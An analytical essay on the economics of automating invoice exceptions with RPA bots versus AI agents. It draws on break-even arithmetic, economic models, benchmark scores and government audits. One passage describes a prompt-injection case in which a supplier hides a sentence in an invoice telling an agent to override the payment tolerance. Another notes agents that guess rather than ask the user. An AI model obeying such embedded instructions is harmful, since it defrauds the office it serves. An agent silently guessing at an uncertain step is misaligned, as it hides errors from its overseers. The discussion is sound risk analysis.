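The bot's build cost comes to about $208 a month over two years. With upkeep, the bot must save $308 a month to break even, which takes 103 cases. If only 50 cases arrive each month, the bot saves $150 a month and upkeep takes $100 of that. Over two years, the office recovers only $1,200 of the build cost and loses $3,800. The agent is much cheaper to set up because it needs a page of instructions rather than a script. It saves only half as much per case because a clerk checks its answers, but it still breaks even at about 13 cases a month.

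Suppose one in five of the invoice office's 10,000 monthly invoices is an exception, four times the rate assumed earlier. The most common kind occurs 400 times a month, the next 400 ÷ 2 = 200 times, the one after that 400 ÷ 3 = 133 times, and so on. That gives 83 kinds, the rarest of which occurs about five times a month. Bots would pay for themselves on only the three most common kinds, which make up 37% of the exceptions. Agents would pay for themselves on about the 30 most common, which make up about 80%. Clerks would still handle the other 50 or so kinds.

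The threshold also depends on how long the automation lasts. If a redesigned screen forces the office to rebuild the bot after six months, the threshold rises from 103 cases a month to about 311.

Volume mattered in telephone automation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T took so long to replace its operators, once more than half of its workforce, with automatic switches. The automatic switch was invented in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978. Operators struggled most in big cities, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of telephones. An exchange with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible pairs, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. Switches were therefore profitable only in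 larger markets, and they spread as the technology improved and the markets grew.

Feigenbaum and Gross also found a cost that the break-even rule leaves out. AT&T had built its billing, prices, equipment and customer relations around its operators, and it had to change many of these before the switches were much use. An office that automates invoice exceptions may likewise have to change how the dock records deliveries, and most of that expense would count against the first kind of case it automates.

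### When a new kind of case needs no setup

An agent may not even need a page of instructions for each kind of case. Without one, an extra kind adds no build cost or upkeep, so the rule requires only that the saving per case be positive, however few cases there are. The office still has to connect the agent to its systems and test it, but it can spread that expense over all 83 kinds.

Premise 2 then depends on what it costs to run the agent and check its answers. Running it is cheap. The agent that Schulz and colleagues built to fetch medical reports cost about 19 cents per report, the same as about 22 seconds of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. That figure covers cloud computing and the language model but not the developers' time. The portal labeled exams so inconsistently that the developers had to find another way to identify the reports, and they added a module to catch duplicates. The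 bot was about 16 cents cheaper per report, so if it had cost $1,000 more to build than the agent, it would have needed about 6,400 reports to recover the extra cost.

The time clerks spend checking an agent's answers reduces what it saves. Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour takes 20 minutes to settle an exception or 8 minutes to check an agent's answer, and has to redo one answer in five. The average with the agent is 8 + 20 ÷ 5 = 12 minutes, so it saves 8 minutes, or $4, before running costs. For a routine invoice that takes 4 minutes to process and 3 to check, the average is 3 + 4 ÷ 5 = 3.8 minutes, so the agent saves only 10 cents, which may not cover the cost of running it. If a clerk checks everything, an agent can pay for itself on long, rare cases and lose money on short, common ones, which is the reverse of the pattern for bots.

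Some answers take as long to check as to produce. If an agent reports that the 20 missing desks went upstairs, a clerk can confirm it only by asking someone who has seen them. The office could skip the check, but if one unchecked answer in a hundred leads to a $500 loss, errors cost an average of $5 per case, half of what the clerk would have cost.

When cases are rare, it is also harder to show that skipping the check is safe. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* cases produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). For a kind of exception that occurs 400 times a month, one flawless month is enough to show that the agent probably errs in fewer than 1% of cases. For a kind that occurs five times a month, a flawless year gives only 60 cases, and the error rate could still be as high as 5%. The office could test the rare kinds together, but a good average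 might hide one kind that the agent always gets wrong. Rarity therefore still makes automation more expensive, mainly because of checking rather than building.

### The share of cases and the share of labor

If software handles 80% of an office's cases, the office probably saves much less than 80% of the labor, because the remaining cases usually take longer. Suppose the 8,000 routine invoices take 4 minutes each and the 2,000 exceptions take 20:

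- routine invoices: 8,000 × 4 = 32,000 minutes
- exceptions: 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 minutes

Automating every routine invoice removes 32,000 of the 72,000 minutes and leaves 56% of the labor.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If only one invoice in twenty were an exception, automating the rest would leave 21% of the staff time. For 20% of cases to use 80% of the resources, as van der Aalst suggests, each exception would have to take 16 times as long as a routine case, or 64 minutes in this office.

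*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives a general formula for the reviews companies carry out before buying or building software, and it also applies to invoices. The exceptions' share of the labor equals their share of the cases multiplied by how long they take relative to the average case. The average invoice takes 7.2 minutes and an exception takes about 2.8 times as long, so exceptions make up 20% of invoices but 20% × 2.8 = 56% of the labor.

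Automation can also make the remaining work slower. In one of Canale's examples, exceptions account for 40% of the original labor, but each takes 50% longer after automation, so together they take up 60% of the original labor. That could happen if clerks had to work out what the software had already done. In the invoice office, the same slowdown would raise the time spent on exceptions from 40,000 to 60,000 minutes. If clerks also spent a minute checking each routine invoice, the total would be 68,000 minutes, or 94% of the original labor, even though the software had processed 80% of the invoices.

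When volume is low, supporting the software can take more time than automation saves. Canale gives the example of a type of review that occurs five times a month and takes staff 120 hours in total. Automation cuts this to 108 hours, but the software needs 66 hours of human support, which brings the total to 174. With 95 reviews a month and the same 66 hours of support, automation would cut total hours by 7%. Canale chose these inputs for illustration, so they show only that such a loss is possible.

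The arithmetic also shows that agents could save the most labor on exceptions, because many offices have already automated much of their routine work. If the invoice office has automated all of its routine work, an agent that cuts the clerks' time per exception from 20 minutes to 12 would save 40% of the remaining labor, even if a clerk checked every answer.

### A bank's deposits and exceptions

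In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied the same technology in two departments of one of the 20 largest US banks, which they called Cabot Bank. They interviewed staff over 15 months, observed each department for about ten hours, and used the bank's figures on productivity and pay. The deposits department downstairs processed 2.8 million checks a day. It sent about 3% of them upstairs to the exceptions department, which dealt with overdrafts, requests to stop payment, large checks that needed signature verification, and fraud.

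Before 1994, a "proof machine operator" at a bank removed the staples from a bundle of checks, typed in each amount, and made sure the total matched the deposit slip. That year the bank introduced cameras that photographed the checks and software that read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of them. People still removed staples, deciphered bad handwriting and investigated deposits that did not add up, and the bank split these tasks into three narrower jobs. The number of workers per million checks fell from 67 to 53. Hourly pay had averaged $10.03 before the split. Afterward it was $9.51 for removing staples, $11 for investigating deposits, and $13.50 with bonuses for the fastest typists.

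Upstairs, clerks had specialized by type of exception. If a customer wrote a large check that would overdraw the account and then stopped payment on it, three clerks might each search a box for the same check, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer for both an overdraft and a stopped payment. At the clerks' suggestion, managers gave each clerk a block of accounts and responsibility for every exception on them. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 before check images were available, and to 470 once they were, so two-thirds of the reduction came from reorganizing the work. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour (in 1998 dollars), and managers began to recruit college graduates.

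The bank's figures support the idea that exceptions take up most of the labor. In 1998 the deposits department had 148 workers. The exceptions department needed at least 470, about three-quarters of the combined staff, to handle about 3% of the checks. Each exception took more than 100 times as much labor as processing an ordinary check.

But the bank fits premise 2 poorly, because its exceptions were not rare. About 95% of the clerks had worked on three types, so there was more than enough volume to repay a large build cost. According to Autor and colleagues, the obstacle was that computers of the time could only follow rules spelled out by a programmer, and nobody could spell out the rules for much of this work. They give the same explanation for the staples, which had nothing to do with exceptions. The break-even rule assumes that someone can build the automation at some price, but nobody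 could build it for the bank's exceptions. AI agents relax that constraint because they do not need a complete set of rules.

### O-ring and weak-link models

The bank ended up with fewer exceptions clerks, but it paid them more. Two related economic models predict that the steps left to people will limit the gain from automation and become more valuable.

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the final product. If a process has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Perfecting one step raises that to 39%. If the other nine steps are already perfect, the same improvement raises the success rate from 90% to 100%, a gain about two and a half times as large.

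In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several steps, where output is the product of the quality of each step. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a clerk spends two hours on each of four steps, and the quality of each step equals the hours spent on it. Output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If machines take over two steps at the same quality, the clerk can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. The clerk's time is now worth more, so pay can rise even though machines do half the steps. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts based on adding up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

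The weak-link model makes a similar point about quantity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this formula for output *Y*, where *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i*:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task. With σ = ½ and two tasks, the formula for total output becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂.

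The invoice office is an example of this version. If its clerks handled only routine invoices, they could process 72,000 ÷ 32,000 = 2.25 months' worth in a month. If they handled only exceptions, they could settle 72,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.8 months' worth. Since 1/2.25 + 1/1.8 = 1, they can do one month's worth of both in a month. If software made the routine invoices instantaneous, 1/*Y*₁ would fall to zero and output would rise to 1.8, the limit set by the exceptions. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about computers: people have access to 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

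Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the United States had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines it already used, its private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. The figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. It still suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving automation of old ones, as in the invoice office.

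### How well the models fit office work

The O-ring model describes steps that all contribute to one product, but an office's cases are mostly separate. An invoice for chairs can go out while an invoice for desks is on hold, and an error in one does not spoil the other. The model better fits the steps within a single case. If an agent misreads a delivery note, the correction it drafts will be wrong even if it is well written.

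Demand is a bigger difference. The people left in a partly automated process gain most when lower costs or better quality attract more customers, but suppliers don't send more invoices when an accounts department gets faster. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that if demand does not grow with productivity, a sector needs fewer workers, even if those who remain earn more. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans also expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work. In his example, an accounting clerk loses the routine bookkeeping and keeps the exceptions. The job becomes harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay can rise while employment falls. At the bank, pay upstairs rose by 27% as the number of clerks needed for the same work fell by 28%.

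The models also do little to predict how long a step will remain a weak link. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as improving all tasks alike, when companies have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. He adds that AI may behave more like additional workers than a better machine, which would ease the shortage of human labor that limits growth in their model. Both points apply to the invoice office. Once it has automated its routine invoices, the only savings left are in the exceptions, so vendors will focus on them.

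A step that a person does faster may still go to an agent if the agent also does the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI can do several consecutive steps as a "chain", and a person checks only the final result. Suppose settling an exception means finding the delivery note, comparing it with the order and drafting a correction. The agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a check takes 3 minutes, and the clerk checks again after each failed attempt. Comparing the documents takes the clerk 2 minutes, while checking the agent's comparison takes an average of 3 ÷ 0.95 = 3.2 minutes, so the clerk should do that step if it stands alone. But if the agent does the steps before and after it, the clerk has to check each of those separately, and the total averages 8.3 minutes. If the agent does all three, the clerk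 checks only the finished correction, and the average is 3 ÷ 0.95³ = 3.5 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues found the pattern this predicts when they combined descriptions of work processes with data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. The steps done by AI were consecutive far more often than chance would produce, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighboring steps. When the steps that AI could do were scattered through a process, people used it for fewer of them. These findings are correlations. In one of the two datasets, a language model supplied the order of the steps, but the other dataset came from practitioners' documentation and gave similar results.

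Longer chains are also more likely to fail. Canale tested three models on 300 invented company projects, each with a series of reviews. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 95% of individual reviews right but got every review right on only 77% of projects. For the weakest, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the figures were 74% and 25%. Conventional software that applied the same rules to the same structured facts got all 1,700 reviews right, so an office could make its chains more reliable by using such software for steps with explicit rules.

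A single check at the end also works only if earlier mistakes are visible in the result. If the agent guessed wrong about the missing desks, the mistake would not show, because the receipt it entered would make all the documents match.

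## Brittle interfaces

The break-even calculation included $100 a month for a bot's upkeep, but repairs can easily cost more than that. One cause of these repairs is brittle interfaces, connections between programs that stop working after a small change to either program.

### How a bot works through a screen

The invoice office's bot copies the count of received desks from the dock's program into the accounting program. It has to log in first, so the office has to store a password that the bot can read. Alexiou (2020), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, warns that anyone with access to the bot can then retrieve the password. If the dock's program makes users change passwords every 90 days, the bot will fail on day 91 unless someone has updated the stored password.

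Next, the bot has to find the field that holds the quantity. Developers have three main ways to tell it where to look:

- A selector describes the field as it appears in the program's code, for example "the text box named *qty_received* on the receipts form". It usually survives a change of layout but fails if someone renames the field.
- A screen position is a pair of coordinates, such as 400 pixels across and 220 down. It fails if the field moves or the bot runs on a screen of a different size.
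- Image matching searches the screen for a saved picture of a button or label. A new color or font can be enough to defeat it.

In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, Stephan Blasilli, a manager at an energy company, recommends having the bot search for the label next to a field or use keyboard shortcuts. This is more reliable than depending on the layout, but the vendor may change the label in its next release.

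The bot also has to wait for each page to load. If the developer set a fixed delay of three seconds and the page takes five, the bot may look for a field that is not there yet and stop, or it may copy the number from the previous order, which is still on the screen.

Some programs let the bot read their text directly. With others, it has to recognize the characters in an image of the screen, which Alexiou considers a last resort. If the software misses the decimal point in $1000.00, it reads the invoice amount as $100,000. The bot then pastes the number into the accounting program and clicks "save". If a new pop-up covers the button, the click may land on the pop-up, and a bot that does not check the result will record the job as done.

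When a bot cannot log in or find a field, it stops and reports a system exception, and the invoices wait until someone repairs the bot. Other failures go unnoticed. Suppose the dock sends its receipts as a spreadsheet, and someone inserts a unit price column where the quantity column used to be. The bot then reads a desk's $90 price as 90 desks received, when the dock received only 80. The supplier has billed for 100, which is 11% more than 90 and within the 15% tolerance, so the office pays for 20 desks it did not receive.

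An office could ask clerks to look for such errors, but Alexiou notes that people tend to agree with a bot that is usually right. A thorough check would mean redoing the bot's work.

### How often bots break

Most figures on broken bots come from vendors. Tricentis' *RPA Reality Check* presents a November 2019 survey, which the company commissioned from Forrester Consulting, in which 45% of firms dealt with broken bots at least weekly and fewer than one in five were very effective at making bots resilient. Firms whose bots relied heavily on hand-written scripts were 1.5 times more likely to say that breakages affected costs or revenue, a finding that favored Tricentis because it sold tools that needed little scripting.

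IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* reports that in a May 2022 survey for another vendor, Robocorp, 69% of respondents and 84% of those in finance had broken bots at least once a week. For 41% of respondents, a repair took over five hours. Robocorp, which specializes in open-source tools, used the survey to argue for them.

The difference between 45% and 69% does not show that bots became less reliable, because the surveys covered different groups. Forrester surveyed decision makers, while Robocorp's survey focused on IT teams, who probably hear about more of the failures. Neither vendor's summary gives the number of bots per firm. A weekly breakage would be a serious problem for a firm with five bots, but a firm with 200 would have about one a week even if each bot broke only once every four years. The surveys therefore show that many firms repair bots routinely, but not how often a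 typical bot fails.

Repair costs make it harder to justify automating rare cases. If a developer costs $60 an hour and a repair takes five hours, one breakage a month costs $300. Increasing the bot's monthly upkeep from $100 to $300 raises its break-even point from 103 cases a month to about 169.

### How agents operate software

An agent that works through the screen takes a screenshot, has a language model choose an action such as clicking at a certain position or typing a number, takes another screenshot to see what happened, and repeats. Some agents also read the page's code or its accessibility tree, a text outline of buttons and labels that browsers provide for screen-reading software. Nobody has to tell the agent where the quantity is, because it looks for something on the page that seems to mean "quantity received".

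Agents can avoid the screen if the software has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that it accepts from other programs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compared the approaches on 729 tasks in three business systems, using the same four models for each. Agents that worked through the screen completed 69–80% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents that wrote their own API commands completed 73–79% and cost less. With Claude Opus 4.6, they cost an average of $1.22 per task instead of $3.97.

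A third group of agents could use only a ready-made catalog of commands, and completed 33–39% of tasks. When asked to order an iPad, the agent with the catalog found the product but had no command for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket. The agent using the screen got lost on the order page. The agent that wrote its own commands sent badly formatted requests and tried addresses that did not exist, but it corrected itself after each error and placed the order.

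All the researchers worked for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three systems, and they deliberately chose software with usable APIs. RPA spread partly because much office software lacks them. Alexiou lists closed systems with poor APIs or none, and old systems written in obsolete programming languages. An agent would still have to operate these through the screen.

### Scores on computer-use tests

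OSWorld, released in 2024, became the standard test of whether agents can use a computer. It has 369 tasks on ordinary desktop software, such as filling the background of a picture with green. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best agent at the time completed about 12%. Epoch AI, a research group, found that only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 steps. By August 2026, the best system had reached 90.2% on a revised version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The human figure comes from the original version, so the comparison is rough, but agents now appear to do short desktop tasks at least as well as the people in that test.

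The same project's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, reacting to a message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Two people worked through every task to confirm it was possible, but the test has no human success rate to compare with agents'.

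Each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent must pass them all to complete the task, but it gets partial credit for the ones it passes. At the launch in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. Steel.dev, which collects published results, later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, although Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 89.3% in partial credit for that model on part of an updated version, OSWorld 2.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5%.

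Partial credit makes agents look closer to finishing than they are. An agent that passes 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints scores 89%, but one of the three it missed might be the amount of a claim. Agents are also becoming faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for the new model in a simulation, compared with 75 for the previous one.

Other researchers have built tests around business software:

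| Test | Tasks | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ (ServiceNow) | 682 on ServiceNow's software | 93.9% | 42.7% on the simplest level, 0% on the hardest (GPT-4o) |
| UI-CUBE (UiPath), simple | 136 single interactions, such as picking a date | 97.9% | 67–85% |
| UI-CUBE (UiPath), complex | 90 longer tasks, some on copies of SAP, Salesforce and Workday screens | 61.2% | 9–19% |
| SaaS-Bench | 106 workflows on 23 real business applications | – | under 4% |

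The first three rows come from *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) and the last from *SaaS-Bench* (2026). The models in those three rows date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o is from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents. The human participants scored low on UI-CUBE's complex tasks because they had never used the software, had to type some answers in a strict format, and failed a task if they made a single mistake.

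The SaaS-Bench result, published in May 2026, is more troubling. The paper attributes the failures to poor planning, losing track of the state of the work and failing to recover from errors. Agents do better on shorter jobs in web software. *NorthCUA Technical Report*, published in November 2026, gives a success rate of 83.0% for store administration tasks in the WebArena-Verified test.

Salesforce's test, *SCUBA* (2025), is useful mainly for its design. Its 300 tasks are based on interviews with administrators and sales staff about their work in the company's software. Some tasks include a condition that a simple recorded script would not account for, such as switching on a feature first if it is off.

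### What agents fix

These tests measure adaptation to changed screens only indirectly. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own copies of websites so that their layouts stay the same. But the agents it tests work without a script for each screen, so a moved button should matter little to them. An agent can also close an unexpected pop-up, wait for a slow page and read the column headings in a spreadsheet, though it still needs a valid password.

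The strongest evidence that agents are brittle comes from Cristescu and colleagues, who ran the same tasks at three screen resolutions. Anthropic's agent completed 89% of the simple tasks at the lowest resolution but only 37.5% at the highest. UiPath's own agent, running on GPT-5, fell from 94% to 69%. Newer models are much better at finding things on a screen. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model.

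By mid-2026, screen control was no longer the main obstacle on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents that forgot a constraint, missed new information, skipped a final check or guessed when they should have asked the user.

An agent that guesses when an interface changes can turn an obvious failure into an unnoticed one. Suppose the vendor of the dock's software replaces "quantity received" with two fields, "quantity delivered" and "quantity accepted". A bot that cannot find its field stops on every invoice until a developer repairs it. An agent would carry on, and if it chose "quantity delivered", the office would start paying for damaged desks and might not find out for months.

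### What agents add

Given the same screen and data, a bot normally does the same thing every time, but an agent may not. Agent S3, a system that Cristescu and colleagues cite, scored 62.6% on OSWorld with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it could choose the best of ten. The extra attempts could help only because some succeeded where others failed. A successful trial run is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a bot. An agent that processes a certain kind of invoice correctly 90% of the time has a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting all three invoices right in a trial, and the office might conclude that it is reliable.

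An agent's behavior can also change when nobody in the office has changed anything. Most offices rent their models from providers that often replace them. A newer model may be better on average and still behave differently in a way that matters. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question, continue with other work, and make its own assumptions on minor points if nobody answers. An office that relied on its agent to stop and wait would have to test the new model before switching to it. Customers can also lose access to a model, as Anthropic's did for a time with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A changed or missing model can affect every process that runs on it, whereas a changed screen stops only the bots that use that screen.

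The third new weakness is hostile text. A supplier could hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to ignore the tolerance and approve payment in full. A bot would at worst copy the sentence into a field, but an agent may treat it as an instruction. Newer models are not necessarily much harder to attack. When Anthropic tested how vulnerable its models were to attacks while working as agents, Claude Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker can also keep trying. If each hidden sentence independently had a one in 200 chance of working, an attacker who sent 200 invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

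An office can keep some of a bot's predictability by having an agent write the script. The agents in the ServiceNow study could save and reuse scripts that had worked. In the invoice office, such a script could do the routine copying the same way every day. If a renamed field stopped it, the agent could examine the new screen and propose a repair for a developer to test, which might take minutes instead of five hours. This would not help with the extra column in the spreadsheet, because the column would not stop the script.

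## What workflow software and RPA achieved

Premise 3 of the argument from exceptions is that earlier automation left the rare cases to people. If exceptions held back workflow software and bots, their record is a warning about agents, but it is weaker evidence if companies mostly chose the wrong work to automate or managed the software badly.

### The claim that 30 to 50% of projects fail

The widely repeated statistic that 30 to 50% of RPA projects fail goes back to EY's *Get ready for robots*, a 2016 brochure in which the consulting firm wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY did not give the number of projects, the period, or what it counted as failure. Companies often called the firm in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it probably saw a higher proportion of failures than was typical. EY also wrote that many deployments had succeeded.

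Three years later, EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the same range to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". The range is a consultant's impression of first RPA projects.

The EY brochure is more useful on causes. It lists ten common mistakes, most of them in management, such as having no business case, not deciding who would run the bots, or forgetting the IT infrastructure. Two are about difficult work. Companies tried to automate highly complex processes because staff found them painful, and they tried to remove people from a process altogether. EY advised automating the lowest-value 70% of a process and leaving the rest to people, at least at first.

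EY also estimated how much time ignoring this advice would add. A simple process should take two to four weeks to automate. Automating the last 30% as well often involves "convoluted exception handling" and adds another two to four weeks. In EY's example, a company that also uses an overly bureaucratic development method and poorly trained staff needs 10 to 15 weeks in total, so exceptions account for about a quarter to a third of the delay. The advice directly supports premise 3, because one of the largest RPA consultancies was telling clients to leave the hard part of the work to people on grounds of cost.

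### What companies reported

*The robots are ready. Are you?*, a 2017 survey by Deloitte, another consulting firm with automation clients, drew more than 400 responses. It found that 53% of organizations had started with RPA but only 3% had 50 or more robots. A year later, Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* put the share with 50 or more robots at 4%. These figures measure the size of deployments rather than their success, since a company may need only six robots.

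Many companies were satisfied with the results. In the 2017 survey, those that had implemented and expanded RPA reported that it paid for itself in 11.5 months on average (companies running pilots expected 9.3), and 61% said it had cut costs as much as they had hoped. Only 32 respondents answered these questions, so the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 78%. IDM's *Robotic roll-outs reap results says Deloitte* reports that in the 2018 survey, 81% of those who had implemented or expanded RPA said it had reduced costs.

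Deloitte's 2022 survey of 479 executives found that 74% of organizations were implementing RPA. Those past the pilot stage reported an average cost reduction of 32% from RPA and related tools. But over half of all respondents had not calculated their savings, so the average presumably comes from the companies that kept better records. The executives may also have been too positive, since they were judging programs their own organizations had paid for. Researchers may have been too positive as well, since *Robotic Process Automation – A Systematic Literature Review and Assessment Framework* (2020) notes that publications seldom mentioned negative effects.

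Process fragmentation was the top barrier in four successive surveys up to 2022. Deloitte uses the term for immature, disjointed processes that are hard to manage as a single flow. Fragmentation is different from having many exceptions, but it can divide a common type of case into several rare ones. Suppose a company receives 120 requests a month to change a supplier's bank details. A bot with the costs assumed earlier breaks even at about 103 cases a month, so it would pay for itself. If the requests are split evenly among four departments, each with its own form and order of steps, each department handles 30 a month, too few to justify a bot. The requests are no harder than before, and each may be normal in its own department.

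McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs* describes a professional-services firm that tried to automate the work of 20 people who handled transactions manually, hoping to save 60% of the labor cost. The team served hundreds of customers, each with its own requirements, through more than five input systems with different formats. The developers built an automation with hundreds of variations that still needed manual help at several points and was very hard to maintain, and the firm abandoned it.

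RPA failed here because of a long tail of exceptions. The firm's IT department replaced the project with a traditional integration of the systems instead of simply returning the work to people. RPA was supposed to make this "inside-out" approach unnecessary.

McKinsey's example of a global bank is harder to interpret. The bank drew up a multimillion-dollar plan that began with basic RPA. It first expected to capture 80% of the potential value in the first year, but lowered that estimate to 50%, then to 30%, and finally to less than 10% once development was under way. It then spent more than a year on a platform that combined RPA with AI, with much the same result. McKinsey lists poor input data, too many variations between clients and undocumented procedures as typical causes of such problems, but does not specify which affected the bank.

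The 80% may also have been unrealistic from the start. In another organization, McKinsey found that basic RPA could address only 12–18% of general and administrative tasks. Adding other tools, including language processing and better workflow software, raised this to 21–27%.

### Three government audits

US government auditors could check savings claims that survey firms had to take on trust. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started its RPA program in 2018, and in March 2022 its technology office reported that 14 bots were in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. HUD's Office of Inspector General asked the offices that were supposed to be using the bots. According to its report, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), only seven distinct bots were in use, and they saved about 1,015 hours a year, or 7% of the hours claimed.

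The bot-by-bot figures explain where the other 12,629 hours went:

| Bots | Hours claimed | Hours saved | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing open financial obligations | 9,100 | 0 | Development took about three years, and staff had already done the work manually |
| Surveying grant recipients by email | 2,100 | 0 | HUD cut the scope, which reduced the expected saving to 24 hours, and had not yet used the bot |
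| Internal billing (three bots) | 1,500 | 501 | HUD credited each bot with the 500 hours that all three saved together |
| Training and grant notices (three bots) | 430 | 0 | Offices abandoned two and had not yet used the third |
| All others | 514 | 514 | Users agreed with the estimates |
| Total | 13,644 | 1,015 | |

Two bots account for almost nine-tenths of the gap. None of the explanations in the table involves a case that a bot could not handle. The evaluators found that some bots had not worked as intended and that developers had dropped planned functions, and awkward cases may have caused some of these problems. But most of the gap came from delay, poor planning, and estimates that nobody checked after launch.

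HUD also automated work that was too small to repay the cost. It paid a contractor at least $489,885 for a bot that would have saved 100 hours a year by emailing employees who were late with security training. The evaluators thought HUD's spreadsheet and email programs could probably have done the job. Another bot, which reassigned employees' roles in an IT system, cost at least $408,238 and saved an estimated 316 hours a year, or about $250 per hour saved over five years.

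The role-reassignment bot saved more time than any other bot HUD was using. EY had recommended choosing processes in which a bot would replace at least half a full-time job, or roughly 1,000 hours a year. None of HUD's working bots saved even a third of that.

Two federal employees managed the program alongside other duties. HUD's system could keep central logs of the bots' activity, but neither HUD's staff nor the contractor in charge realized that it was not storing them. The technology office therefore did not know that two bots were not operating or that a third was running in a test environment, and it had no record of how often the bots encountered exceptions.

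The evaluators cited the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, as an example of what RPA could achieve, but noted that they had not verified its results. GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption* reported that GSA's 75 automations freed an average of about 3,400 hours each, against a goal of 2,000. In its 2020 financial report, GSA claimed to free more than 240,000 hours a year.

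In November 2023, GSA's inspector general concluded that the agency lacked evidence for its claimed savings. This finding is weaker than the one at HUD, because the true figure may not have been far lower than GSA claimed. Federal Times reports that one GSA bot, which surveys customers about building leases, freed an average of 260 hours a year. One bot below the average is not evidence against the total, but GSA needed a figure like this, supported by records, for every bot.

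The auditors recommended that GSA measure the hours saved objectively and record what each bot cost to develop. In its *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), the GSA Office of Inspector General accepted the agency's corrections in June and required nothing further. The review covered the new procedures and did not confirm the original figure of 240,000 hours.

The third audit is *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Before the IRS awards a contract, an official has to look up the vendor on several websites to check that it is eligible and able to do the work. In May 2019 the IRS introduced a bot to do the lookups. The agency estimated that the bot would save 2.5 hours per contract and 11,250 hours a year. TIGTA estimated that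 it saved 2,740 hours on 1,096 contracts in the first year.

Many officials had not used the bot. TIGTA counted 1,618 contracts on which they might have done the checks manually, and using the bot on these could have saved another 4,045 hours. Managers had trained all 224 contracting staff but did not make the bot compulsory, because the office had never used RPA and they worried that forcing staff to use it would damage morale.

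Low use explains only about half of the shortfall. TIGTA's data covered 2,774 new contracts, so using the bot on all of them would have saved 6,935 hours at 2.5 hours each, still far below the forecast. The IRS may have also counted checks for older contracts, or overestimated the volume.

The bot might still have been a good investment. The IRS valued an official's time at $120 an hour, which makes 2,740 hours worth $328,800. At that rate, the savings would cover the contractor's $376,450 fee in about 14 months. Nobody could calculate the full return, because the IRS had not assigned its other costs to the bot. TIGTA also did not test whether the bot's checks were as accurate as manual ones.

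The IRS still had trouble measuring results after it moved on to other kinds of automation. In June 2026, according to MeriTalk, TIGTA found that the agency had expanded its live chat and chatbot services for taxpayers who owed money without reliable data on how well they worked.

### How much of the shortfall exceptions explain

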